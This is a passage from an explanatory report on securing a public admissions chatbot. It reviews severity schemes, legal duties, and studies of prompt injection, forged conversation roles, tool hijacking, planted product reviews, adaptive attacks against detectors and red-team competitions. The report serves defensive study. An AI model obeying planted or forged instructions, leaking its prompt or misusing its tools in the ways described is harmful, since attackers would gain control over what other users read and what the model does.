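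The outline assumes that AI systems have moderate impact under FIPS 199 and that the organisation has already implemented the moderate set of controls. NIST has invited comments on this assumption and may revise it. If it remains, the overlay will start from a more extensive set of controls than a low-impact chatbot needs. Whether the admissions assistant is low-impact depends on how the department rates a false deadline.

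Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, instead sorts applications into five scopes in its Generative AI Security Scoping Matrix, from using a public AI service to training a model from scratch. An application built on another company's ready-made model belongs in the middle scope. This helps an operator see which security work falls to the model's supplier, but the admissions assistant and a payment agent may both belong in that scope. AWS has since published a separate matrix for agents, with four scopes based on how far an agent can act without human approval. The newer matrix would separate the two, but it wouldn't show that the admissions assistant is open to strangers.

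| Scheme | Basis for sorting | Separates public from staff-only use? | Separates advice from action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 199 | Harm after a breach | No | Only where the harm differs |
| OWASP list (2025) | None; it lists risks | No | No, though it lists excessive agency |
| NIST overlays (in progress) | Type of AI system and use case | Partly, through public-facing input | Yes, with separate treatment of agents |
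| AWS generative AI matrix | How much of the model the organisation builds | No | No |
| AWS agent matrix | Freedom to act without approval | No | Yes |

None of the five schemes covers both who can reach an application and what it can do. An operator therefore can't take a "medium risk" rating directly from any of them, and has to add whichever property the scheme leaves out.

### An attacker's own session and another user's data

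Vulnerability programmes grade individual flaws rather than whole deployments. Companies use them to decide which reports from outside researchers deserve an urgent fix or a payment. Microsoft's and Google's rules cover their own products, so neither company would use them to assess a flaw in the department's assistant. The rules are still useful to the department because both companies have had to decide when a successful prompt injection matters.

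Microsoft (2023) announced its severity classification for AI as a common framework for its engineers and outside researchers. An older triage guide by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) now refers readers to it for severity levels. In the November 2024 version, Microsoft grades a prompt injection by its effect. It is critical if an attacker can extract another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the victim doing anything. It is important, one level lower, if the victim has to click something. If the attacker can only influence the model's output, Microsoft calls it a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately under its responsible AI principles.

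Microsoft puts extraction of the system prompt out of scope, however confidential the prompt is. It rates extraction of another user's input as important if the input is confidential and low if it is general or public, so the same flaw in a chatbot could get either rating depending on what people typed.

Google's criteria (2023) excluded misleading or false content in the researcher's "own session", including jailbreaks and hallucinations. They covered injections that victims can't see and that change the victims' accounts or assets. They also covered injections into tools whose responses are used to make decisions that directly affect other users. A leaked system prompt qualified only if it contained sensitive information. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* kept the own-session exclusion in March 2025.

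Google moved these reports to a dedicated AI programme in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope. However, heise's *Google* lists invisible prompt injections that change a victim's account among the qualifying bugs. In one of its examples, an attacker uses a manipulated calendar entry to open someone's smart shutters. The two reports would be consistent if Google pays for the effect on a victim and not for the injection itself. According to SecurityWeek, Google pays up to $20,000 for changing a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and $15,000 for extracting sensitive data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that bonuses for quality and novelty can raise a single payment to $30,000.

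The following table applies both sets of rules to attacks on a public chatbot. It uses Google's pre-October 2025 criteria for the system prompt.

| Attack | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|
| A user gets false or offensive text on their own screen | Content-related issue | Out of scope |
| A user extracts the system prompt | Not in scope | In scope only if it contains sensitive information |
| An injection makes a tool return another customer's order | Critical, or important if the victim must click | In scope as a leak of sensitive data |
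| Text planted in a document gives other users a false deadline | Content-related issue | Unclear, since no account or data changes |

Microsoft and Google agree on the rows about false text on the attacker's own screen and another customer's order, and both base their grade on whether the attack harms anyone other than the attacker. The false deadline is harder to grade because it harms other people, as a data leak does, but through what they read.

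Microsoft's rules are inconsistent in how they treat the same false output. If an attacker poisons a model's training data and the model then generates content that other users see directly, Microsoft rates the flaw critical. If the attacker plants the same falsehood in a page that the application retrieves, the training data is untouched, so the flaw counts as a prompt injection and its effect on the output counts as a content-related issue. The applicant reads the same wrong date in both cases. This flaw is listed in Microsoft's table, so the discretion Microsoft reserves for classifying unlisted flaws doesn't apply.

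Other programmes grade these attacks differently. 0DIN, a bounty programme for flaws in generative AI, grades prompt injection from low to high and treats extracting a system prompt as a breach of confidentiality that could expose an organisation's strategy or methods. OWASP's view is closer to Google's: it says the danger of a leaked prompt comes from the secrets or access rules that developers put in it. Google's position suits a department whose prompt contains no secrets or access rules.

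### Is misleading output a vulnerability?

The argument for excluding bad content is that a vulnerability report should identify a boundary that someone crossed, a person who was harmed and a fault that an engineer can fix. A false answer on the attacker's own screen usually harms nobody. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* adds that a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so fixing one may achieve little, and that it is hard to tell whether two researchers have found the same one. This is a problem for a programme that pays only the first person to report a flaw.

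Reproducing a report is also difficult, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Google's staff can't always tell whether a report is wrong or describes something that happens once in a hundred attempts. If it happens with probability 0.01, the chance of seeing nothing in 100 attempts is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%.$$

An engineer would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, while reports of leaked data waited in the same queue. The queue has grown since then. Google's *Expanding Transparency* records 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023.

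Google excludes jailbreaks but acknowledges that they have real negative effects, and it asks people to report bad content through its products. Intigriti, a company that runs bounty programmes, draws a similar distinction in *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*. If an injection makes a chatbot look up another customer's order, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System can grade the loss of confidentiality. Intigriti argues that misleading or biased output doesn't fit that system because it harms people, a brand or compliance with regulations, which a technical severity score doesn't measure.

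The opposing argument is that people use the admissions assistant to get accurate information about admissions, so an attacker who makes it mislead applicants damages what the department most needs to protect. A grading scheme that gives the highest severity to stolen data and none to false answers will rate this service as almost free of risk, however many people it misleads. False answers can also harm the operator. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about a fare, although that case would have been outside the scope of a vulnerability programme because no one had attacked the chatbot.

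OWASP's inclusion of misinformation among its ten risks supports this view. Bounty programmes also pay for content alone when they consider it dangerous enough. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a forum post comparing such programmes, describes one that offered up to $25,000 in May 2025 for each new universal jailbreak that drew out dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The programme was open for only about a week, but it shows that a company can write workable rules for content if it defines the harm narrowly, and "a false admissions deadline" would also be a narrow definition.

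The exclusion makes most sense for text that only the attacker sees. It makes much less sense when planted text misleads other users, because an attacker has then harmed them through the application, and an engineer can look for how the text got in. Calling this a content issue puts the report in the wrong queue. Wrong answers that involve no attacker are a separate problem. Labelling each one a vulnerability wouldn't help to fix it, but the department still has to know how often they occur.

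An operator who grades only attacks that cross a security boundary is likely to overlook accuracy. The department could receive a security review with no serious findings while its assistant gives some 200 wrong answers a month. Microsoft's table also has no entry for someone who uses a chatbot as free computing, although that may be the attack that causes the service to close. Google's programme does cover unauthorised use of server-side features and persistent denial of service. Published bug reports won't correct the imbalance either. Google's policy is to automatically publish reports that are submitted from 1 December 2026 and earn $10,000 or more, so content problems excluded from the programme won't appear in that collection.

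Grading by content misses faults that produce no embarrassing text. Testers can produce almost unlimited shocking screenshots, and each one looks like a finding. A department that spends its security budget on preventing them may never check the transcript viewer or the permissions of the account that fetches handbook pages. The full-obedience test would reveal faults in both. Content grading also tends to group rude answers and false deadlines as "bad output", though they do very different harm.

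### Legal duties that don't depend on the grade

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems to ensure that people can know when they are dealing directly with one. The provider can be the department itself if it builds the assistant, or has it built, and offers it under its own name. The provider must tell people clearly, no later than the first interaction, unless the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. A warning that answers may contain mistakes isn't enough if it doesn't mention AI.

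The duty applies even to an application with no tools and no private data. It can apply to organisations outside the EU if they offer a system there or if people there use its output. A university elsewhere that recruits European applicants should assume it needs the notice, which takes one sentence on the page.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to the log if applicants' questions contain personal data. The department then needs a legal basis for keeping the questions and must tell applicants what it collects and why. If someone steals the log, the department has 72 hours after learning of the breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the theft is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The department has to judge that risk from what the stolen messages contained, even if the confidentiality rating is low. One applicant's account of her chemotherapy may be enough to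 require a report.

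## Controlled tests of attacks and defences

Severity schemes grade how bad a successful attack would be. To measure how often attacks succeed, researchers build an application, attack it many times and count the successes. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) tests the setup that most resembles a semi-public application. It examines the plugins that small organisations use to add chatbots to their websites, then simulates one of these chatbots.

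### A simulated shop chatbot

The simulated chatbot was a sales agent for reusable water bottles that used RAG to answer from 35 product pages by the manufacturer Nalgene. The team ran it on 11 commercial models: five from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and three from Google's Gemini family. Some of the models date from 2024 and none came out after mid-2025, so the results are more useful for comparing set-ups than for judging current models.

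Chat models receive their input as a series of messages, each labelled with a role: system for the developer's instructions, user for the visitor's text, assistant for the model's earlier replies, and tool for the results of tool calls. Providers train models to give the system role the most authority, an arrangement called the instruction hierarchy. It works only if the server labels each message correctly. Some plugins accept the conversation history from the visitor's browser without checking it, so a visitor can forge messages under the other roles. The team therefore tried each attack under the user, assistant and system roles. They tested forged system messages only on OpenAI's models, because Anthropic's and Google's accept just one system message.

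The team also compared three system prompts modelled on prompts from live websites. The weak prompt told the chatbot to act as a sales agent and answer positively, but set no firm limits on unrelated tasks. The hardened prompt told it not to do anything unrelated to its role and data. The third prompt added an explicit ban on coding to the hardened prompt.

The attacks had three goals:

- In prompt extraction, the attacker wants to read the system prompt. The team counted a success if the reply contained passages from it.
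- In task hijacking, the attacker wanted a short Python program, which has nothing to do with water bottles.
- In tool hijacking, the attacker misused a tool that posts a notice in one staff channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, when a customer mentions certain topics. The team counted a success if the chatbot posted a web address of the attacker's choice in the channel that the whole company reads. A fraudster could use such a message to send staff to a fake login page.

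The team drafted five versions of each attack and kept the one that worked best in trials on some of the models. It then ran each combination of attack, prompt, role and model ten times.

### What a stricter system prompt prevents

If the server handles roles correctly, an attacker can write only under the user role. The table shows success rates for that case, with 110 runs per cell.

| Attack | Weak prompt | Hardened prompt | Hardened prompt with coding ban |
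|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt extraction | 28% | 0% | 1% |
| Task hijacking | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Tool hijacking | 37% | 38% | 37% |

The hardened prompt stopped task hijacking completely but had no effect on tool hijacking. Kaya and colleagues conclude that resistance to one is largely independent of resistance to the other. This is probably because the hardened prompt forbids work outside the chatbot's role, and sending notices is part of that role. The instructions for using the tool are separate, and hardening the prompt did not change them.

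The study's text reports a success rate of about 20% for task hijacking under the weak prompt, but its results table shows 11 successes in 110 runs, or 10%. All 11 were on Gemini models, 10 of them on Gemini 2.0 Flash. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused every time, even with the weak prompt.

The models differed more on tool hijacking. The average compliance rate was 37%, but no model was close to it. Across the three prompts, the Gemini models complied in all 90 runs and the OpenAI models in 2 of 150. Among Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku complied in all 30 runs and the two larger Sonnet models in 2 of 60. An operator who gives a chatbot a tool therefore needs test results for the specific model, and new ones whenever the model changes.

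Forged roles made most attacks far more successful. With the weak prompt, a forged system message produced the Python program in 98% of runs on OpenAI's models, and a forged assistant message produced it in 59% of runs across all 11 models. The coding ban reduced these rates to 24% and 15%, but both were still higher than the rate with the weak prompt when attackers had only the user role. Kaya and colleagues recommend storing the conversation history on the server, or signing each message so that the server can recognise forgeries. Either measure removes the advantage attackers gain from forged roles on every model.

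The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they look because each model had only ten runs per setting. An attack that works a quarter of the time would fail all ten times with probability $0.75^{10} \approx 6\%$. The runs also repeated the same wording, while a real attacker can rephrase.

For the admissions assistant, these results support adding a system prompt sentence that restricts it to admissions. This takes almost no effort and should stop most casual requests for essays or code. Tool hijacking doesn't matter yet, because the only tool searches a public handbook. It would matter if the department added the button that emails an answer to an address the model supplies.

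### Instructions planted in a product review

Kaya and colleagues also tested an indirect injection, in which the user is innocent. The attacker posts a comment on a product page instructing the chatbot to search the web for a rival brand. The plugin copies the page, including the comment, into the chatbot's knowledge base, so the chatbot can follow the instruction when a customer asks about the product. The team counted the attack as successful if the chatbot ran that search and showed the customer links from it.

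The team varied where the server put the retrieved text. Some plugins add it to the end of the system prompt, and others insert it as a separate message under one of the roles. When the server added the text to the system prompt, the attack succeeded in 28% to 41% of runs, depending on the prompt and on whether tags surrounded the text. The attack succeeded in 6% to 13% of runs when the server inserted the text under the tool role.

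Claude Sonnet 4 obeyed the planted comment in 49 of 60 runs when the text was in the system prompt, and in 2 of 60 when the same text was in a message with the tool role. The instruction hierarchy explains the difference, because a model that follows its system prompt faithfully will also follow a stranger's comment that the server has pasted into that prompt. Some smaller models, such as GPT-4o mini, never obeyed the comment in the system prompt, perhaps because they are worse at following additional instructions of any kind.

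With the tool role, tags around the retrieved text reduced the attack success rate from 9% to 1% on OpenAI's models, but the rate on the Gemini models was higher with tags (28%) than without (19%). An operator who adds tags should therefore check that they help on the model in use.

This attack causes mild cross-user harm, since the customer sees an advertisement for another bottle. Planting a false deadline in the handbook wouldn't require a tool call. The experiment didn't test false statements, so its low rates for the tool role may not apply to them. The department can still give handbook passages the tool role, as recommended, with a small change to the server.

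### Two inexpensive defences

Kaya and colleagues built two prototype defences for developers with little time or money. One of them, UGCBuster, finds user-generated content, such as reviews and comments, so the developer can keep it out of the knowledge base. It groups the parts of a web page by their position in the page's code, then asks an LLM to look for signs of user content, such as usernames, timestamps and question threads. The team checked the results by hand on three pages from each of ten shops. UGCBuster found the right parts of every page, with one false positive, and cost about $0.05 per page. Thirty pages are a small sample, but the approach is sound because a comment can't influence an answer if it never enters the knowledge base.

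In the other defence, an LLM rewrites each tool's instructions to include rules against hijacking, such as a rule to use only the channel and topics that the developer has set. This reduced attack success by 40% to 75%. If the reduction applied evenly to the 37% average for tool hijacking, between 9% and 22% of attacks would still succeed. The reviewers who accepted the study for a 2026 security conference noted that the two defences might not withstand attackers who adapt to them.

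A developer could put the same rule about channels into the server's code, so that the server rejects any other channel, whatever the model writes. That version would pass the full-obedience test. Rewriting the instructions makes most sense where the server can't check an argument, such as the wording of a free-text message.

### Attackers who adapt

A test with fixed attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, because the designers may have tuned the defence to those attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences with attacks that adapt to the defence. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero.

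Nasr and colleagues ran their main automated attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates assistants with access to tools such as calendars, files and messages. In this attack, one language model generates several attack texts, a program tries them on the defended system, and another model scores the results. The first model then uses the scores to revise its texts. The search stopped after 800 tries.

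In the table, the fixed attack is a standard text that comes with the benchmark. The adaptive attack's rate is the share of test cases in which the search found at least one working text. All columns except the last are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Adaptive attack on GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
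| Spotlighting, which marks off text with special characters | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard, a detector | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor, a detector | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| Protect AI, a detector | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard, a detector | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON, which runs the model twice and compares its tool calls | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

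PIGuard and MELON stopped the fixed attack completely, but the adaptive attack still succeeded against them in most cases on Gemini 2.5 Pro. PIGuard was the most resistant, but it almost halved the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completed. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, even without a defence. Testing with that attack alone would have missed the model's vulnerability to the adaptive attack, which succeeded in three-quarters of cases.

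The defences did slow attacks down. When the search succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it took a median of 13 tries without a defence and 46 with PIGuard. An attacker limited to three questions per conversation, as in AI Answers, would need 16 conversations to make 46 tries. That would deter a casual visitor, but a script could do it in minutes unless the server also limited how many questions each user could ask.

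The attackers had advantages that visitors to a public chatbot lack. For example, the search used to attack the detectors had access to the detector's confidence about each text, while a visitor sees only the reply. Nasr and colleagues chose these generous conditions to test whether the defences could be broken, not how hard it would be. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, who are probably the majority of attackers on an admissions page.

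They also left out defences that fix the sequence of tool calls before the model reads any untrusted content. With these defences, the attack would certainly have failed in most of the chosen test cases, because planted text can't add a step to a plan the program has already made. Nasr and colleagues warn that such designs suit only some tasks. The admissions assistant is a good candidate, since every question needs the same single search of the handbook. However, a fixed plan wouldn't stop a planted falsehood from appearing in the answer.

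### What public competitions measured

People are often better than automated searches at finding attacks. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and compared the results with those of an automated search on 29 scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, whereas the search succeeded in 69%. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

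Yet most individual submissions failed. In one challenge against Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the Protect AI detector, 4.8% of submissions succeeded. The competition's success rate could therefore be reported as 100%, counting scenarios that anyone solved, or as under 5%, counting submissions that worked. Without the detector, 2.9% of submissions succeeded, but participants chose how much effort to put into each challenge, so the comparison doesn't show that the detector helped attackers.

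A much larger competition ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Gray Swan AI, which runs public contests in breaking AI systems, held it with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 and made about 1.8 million attack attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. More than 62,000 attempts, about 3.4%, made the agent break its operator's rules, and every model failed on every type of target behaviour.

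The organisers also calculated that direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of user sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. Operators should therefore worry more about who can write the content the model reads than about what visitors type. This favours the admissions assistant, because anyone can type a question but only a few people can edit the handbook.

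A rate of 5.7% per session sounds low, but an attacker can start another session. If each session were an independent trial, the chance of at least one success in $n$ sessions would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.057)^n,$$

which is 44% for ten sessions and 90% for forty. Real sessions aren't independent, since a skilled attacker learns from each failure and an unskilled one may repeat the same mistake. The formula is still a better guide than the single-session rate to what a determined person could achieve.

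Attackers can also share attacks that work. The organisers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that hadn't been in the competition. With a single try, the attacks got models to break the rules for 20% to 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model. With ten tries, most models failed on nearly all the behaviours.

A follow-up competition in late 2025 tested only indirect injection. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, as Dziemian, Lin and colleagues reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The earlier competition's rate was 27.1%, but the difference doesn't prove that models had improved, because the new rates are per attempt instead of per session, the scenarios were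 different, and an attack usually had to leave no trace in the agent's final reply.

Participants in Dziemian and colleagues' study could read the conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which is more information than most real attackers would have. The results are therefore an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single planted message, and the researchers say the results don't measure how often attacks occur in practice. The number of successes on each model rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts, so participants weren't running out of weaknesses to find.

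According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer model, the organisers have repeated the contest several times since then, most recently in August 2026. Operators shouldn't apply the published rates for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to those models' successors. They also can't assume that a newer model is safer, because both Gray Swan competitions found only a weak relation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack.

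### How an accurate detector blocks mostly honest users

The success rates reported so far cover only attacks. A guardrail that screens every question can also raise false alarms on harmless ones, which may leave an applicant without an answer. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested seven detectors for missed attacks and false alarms. The tests used ordinary text, disguised attacks, and 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks because they discuss security, give instructions or mention system prompts.

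The researchers trained three detectors. The best one wrongly flagged 1.24% of ordinary harmless inputs, but 31% of security-related prompts that people had written. No threshold (the score above which a detector raises an alarm) on any of the three kept false alarms on those prompts to 10% while maintaining good overall accuracy.

They also tested four ready-made detectors at their default settings:

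| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms on harmless prompts that resemble attacks |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-PI | 94% | 80% |
| Protect AI | 86% | 22% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 42% | 18% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 37% | 15% |

Llama Guard and PromptGuard have broader purposes than catching prompt injection, which may explain why they missed most attacks. A simple list of suspicious words and patterns did worst, catching 3.5% of attacks and flagging 23% of the harmless prompts that resemble attacks. The attackers in this test didn't adapt to the defences, so the detection rates are optimistic.

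False alarms on unusual prompts are a particular problem for some departments. For example, applicants to a computer science department will ask its admissions assistant about the cybersecurity degree. Shire and Kim deliberately chose difficult prompts, so their 31% rate does not predict the rate for ordinary applicants. But even the 1.24% rate is a problem when attacks are rare.

Suppose the department screens its 6,000 monthly questions with this detector, and suppose generously that it catches every attack. Let $p$ be the share of questions that are attacks, $r$ the share of attacks caught and $f$ the false-alarm rate. The share of blocked questions that come from honest users is then

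$$\frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p) + rp}.$$

With $r = 1$ and $f = 0.0124$, the results are:

| Share of questions that are attacks | Attacks blocked | Honest questions blocked | Honest share of blocked questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 600 | 67 | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 60 | 74 | 55% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6 | 74 | 93% |

The detector is the same in every row, and it blocks nearly the same number of honest questions in each. If one question in 1,000 is an attack, the department would turn away 74 applicants' questions to stop six attacks, most of which would only have shown the attacker a rude answer. For honest questions to make up less than half of those blocked, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 0.1%.

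Overall accuracy conceals this problem. If one question in 1,000 is an attack, a detector that never blocks anything is right 99.9% of the time. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) therefore argues that a detector with acceptable overall scores can still be unsuitable because it blocks too many legitimate prompts. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) instead reports how many attacks each detector catches when its false-alarm rate is held at 1%. It chose each threshold using the same harmless examples it then used to measure the detector, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors, because an operator has to choose the threshold in advance. Even a true false-alarm rate of 1% would block about 60 legitimate questions a month at the department.

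Lower false-alarm rates are possible. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) tested three jailbreak guardrails on 1,805 harmless prompts. Llama Guard rejected 33 (1.83%), GradSafe three (0.17%) and JBShield one (0.06%). But GradSafe and JBShield also let more attacks through, because their rules are more permissive. One rejection is too few for a precise estimate, and JBShield's true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.3%.

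For an agent that can move money, interrupting 74 conversations might be reasonable if one of the six attacks would have emptied a customer's account. The department has no comparable loss to prevent, so blocking messages that a detector flags would probably do more harm than the attacks. It could first run the detector without blocking and log the alarms, so that staff can see how many legitimate questions are flagged before they let it block anyone.

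### Detecting off-topic requests

A public chatbot can also check whether a question is on topic. An applicant who asks for a history essay isn't using an attack technique, so an injection detector may not flag the request. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) describes a guardrail built at Singapore's Government Technology Agency that compares the user's message with the system prompt and estimates whether the message is relevant.

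Developers usually have no real user questions before launch, so Chua and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate examples. It produced more than two million pairs of a system prompt and a user message, half of them off-topic, and the researchers trained small classifiers on a portion of these pairs. On 17,201 test pairs, the best classifier caught 99% of the off-topic messages, and 99% of the messages it flagged were off-topic. Instructing GPT-4o to refuse off-topic questions gave 97% and 94% respectively.

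Those figures depend on half of the messages being off-topic, which is unlikely on an admissions page, so they understate the advantage the classifier would have in use. They imply false-alarm rates of about 1% for the classifier and 6% for the instruction to GPT-4o. If 300 of the department's 6,000 questions were off-topic, the classifier would catch 297 of them and wrongly refuse 57 relevant questions, while the instruction would catch 291 and wrongly refuse about 350.

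These 2024 results come from invented messages, and newer models may follow such an instruction better. Real questions are also messier, so a classifier trained on invented ones could misjudge a fragment such as "How to apply for dental?" Chua and colleagues acknowledge that real use may differ and suggest retraining the classifier when real questions become available. Accuracy fell on unfamiliar data, with the classifier that did best on invented messages catching only 74% of a set of harmful prompts written for a local context.

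The classifiers took about 0.03 seconds per question on an older graphics processor, so they could reject a coding request before the operator pays for the main model to process it. An applicant who is wrongly refused can still read the handbook. For these reasons, an off-topic check suits the department better than an injection detector, provided its refusals link to the relevant page.

### From success rates to incidents

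The harm that an operator should expect from one type of attack is

$$\text{expected harm} = N \times s \times h,$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts, $s$ the success rate and $h$ the harm from each success. Controlled tests estimate $s$, and only for the attackers who took part. Contestants knew their target, got immediate feedback and worked for prizes, which makes them more successful than most visitors. A test that repeats one fixed text can err in the other direction, because it gives the attacker no chance to learn.

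The harm $h$ depends on the deployment. In the shop experiment, a successful task hijacking produced one short program at the shop's expense, while a successful tool hijacking showed the whole company a link chosen by the attacker. The rates of 10% and 37% therefore understate how much worse the second attack is.

The number of attempts can matter more than the success rate. If curious visitors to the admissions assistant start 20 attacks a month and each has a 5.7% chance of success, about one will succeed. A script that sends one attempt every ten seconds makes 8,640 a day, and about 490 would succeed at the same rate. A better model that reduced the rate to 1% would still allow about 86 successes a day. With the original model, a limit of 50 messages per user per day would allow about three, although an attacker with several accounts could multiply that number. Laboratory tests cannot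 estimate the number of attempts, $N$, because the researchers decide how many attacks to make, so operators have to get it from the logs of live services.

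## Measurements of chatbots on public websites

Before they built their simulated shop, Kaya and colleagues surveyed the chatbots that small organisations put on real websites. These chatbots run on plugins, which are add-ons that connect a site to a commercial model. The site owner writes a system prompt and supplies documents, but doesn't need to program. A university department without developers might well build its admissions assistant this way.

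The survey measures exposure, meaning how many chatbots have an exploitable weakness. Evidence that people outside research exploit such weaknesses comes from other sources, and much of it concerns a different kind of target.

### Who runs these chatbots

The team searched for "ChatGPT Chatbot" in the plugin directory of WordPress, the most widely used system for building websites. They kept seven of the 116 results after discarding plugins that had fewer than 50 installations, didn't run a chatbot or couldn't use a site's own content. They added ten commercial plugins that work on any site, but left out larger customer service platforms such as Zendesk and Intercom, which they considered less prone to these flaws. The results therefore describe the cheaper end of the market.

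Each plugin leaves a recognisable trace in a page's code. Kaya and colleagues searched for these traces in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found them on 10,417 sites in the August 2024 edition and 17,474 in the April 2025 edition. This is a rise of 68%, or 56% excluding two plugins that have no August figure.

The team checked 200 of these sites by hand in September 2024 and found that 162 displayed a chatbot, of which 125 answered questions. At that rate, the August list contained about 6,500 working chatbots. Thirteen of the 37 broken ones had run out of their OpenAI quota, but an outsider can't tell whether the owner had stopped paying or a stranger had used it up.

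The site owners included universities, local governments, charities, manufacturers and international airports, along with many small businesses, shops and personal blogs. About 7.5% of the sites were among the million most popular on the web.

Most of these chatbots could do little except answer. The most widely used plugin, which was on about 7,600 sites in April 2025, had introduced tools that February. The team found 144 chatbots with a tool switched on, 42 of which used tools written by the site's own developers. Leaked descriptions of these tools suggested functions such as order lookup, database access and password recovery. Such functions can take a chatbot out of the medium-risk category.

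### How a visitor can rewrite the conversation

A model doesn't remember earlier messages, so the application has to send it the whole conversation with each new question. The application must therefore store the conversation somewhere between questions. Eight of the 17 plugins, which about 8,000 sites used, rely on the visitor's browser to send it back. A question then travels as follows:

1. The browser sends the new question together with the earlier messages, each labelled with a role.
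2. The server adds the system prompt and any documents it has fetched.
3. The server passes everything to the model without checking that the earlier messages are genuine.
4. The model answers as if the whole conversation had taken place.

A visitor who edits the request in the first step can change what the chatbot appears to have said, or add messages that nobody sent. All eight plugins accept forged messages under the assistant role, and seven also accept them under the system role.

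Forged messages defeat the instruction hierarchy because the model ranks messages by their labels. Providers train models on examples in which a message labelled "user" tries to override the developer, and the model learns to refuse. A forged system message has the developer's label, so the same training makes the model more likely to follow it. The genuine system prompt is still there, but the model can't distinguish it from the forged one. A forged assistant message probably works by making the model appear to have agreed already, so that it continues in the same way.

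Web developers have long known not to trust data that a browser sends back, but Kaya and colleagues note that this flaw went unnoticed for nearly two years. During that time, researchers catalogued more than ten ordinary web vulnerabilities in each of the study's two most popular WordPress plugins.

### What 300 live chatbots revealed

The team tested the flaw on 300 randomly chosen sites that used the most popular plugin, by trying to extract each chatbot's system prompt.

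| Method | Chatbots that revealed their system prompt |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 1% |
| Forged assistant message | 55% |
| Forged system message | 56% |

In total, 219 chatbots (73%) revealed their prompts. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of forgery, because the forged messages also claimed that engineers were debugging the chatbot, and the plain request had no such story. In the simulation, which used the same story under every role, forging an assistant message had a larger effect with the hardened prompt, where it raised the success rate from 0% to 38%, than with the weak one, where the rate rose from 28% to 41%.

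The researchers had no copies of the real prompts to compare with the replies. They counted an extraction as successful if the reply contained at least three sentences that read like instructions to a chatbot, and a model could have invented some of these. But 31% of the extracted prompts were exact copies of published templates, which a model is unlikely to produce by chance.

Those templates also show that most attackers would gain little from extracting a prompt. Kaya and colleagues classed 76% of the prompts as minor, non-sensitive variations on templates, most of which the plugin's developer had provided. Owners had typically given the chatbot a name, adjusted its tone or added a business address. An attacker who knows a prompt's wording can design an attack against it, but for these sites he could work from the template without extracting the prompt. This supports Microsoft's decision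 to leave prompt extraction out of its severity scale, at least for chatbots of this kind.

About 5% of the prompts included instructions to collect names, contact details or other personal information. Disclosing such an instruction harms nobody, but when the chatbot follows it, personal data ends up in the log and goes to the model's provider and the plugin company. Owners who assume that their chatbot holds only casual questions should check whether their own prompt includes such an instruction.

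Several other leaks were more serious than the leaked prompts, and none required prompt injection. One plugin, active on more than 130 sites, made the visitor's browser contact OpenAI directly, which exposed the site's API key to any visitor. Someone with that key can spend the owner's money without using the chatbot. Some live chatbots disclosed email addresses and past exchanges with customer service.

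*Wild Chatbots*, an earlier poster from the same project (Landerer, Martinez and colleagues), reported that three plugins exposed the exact text of documents that administrators had uploaded. More than 250 university websites used those plugins, and the documents could include non-public information such as email addresses. A department that uploads a staff contact list so that its assistant can direct enquiries should assume that it has published the list.

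### How a review reaches another customer

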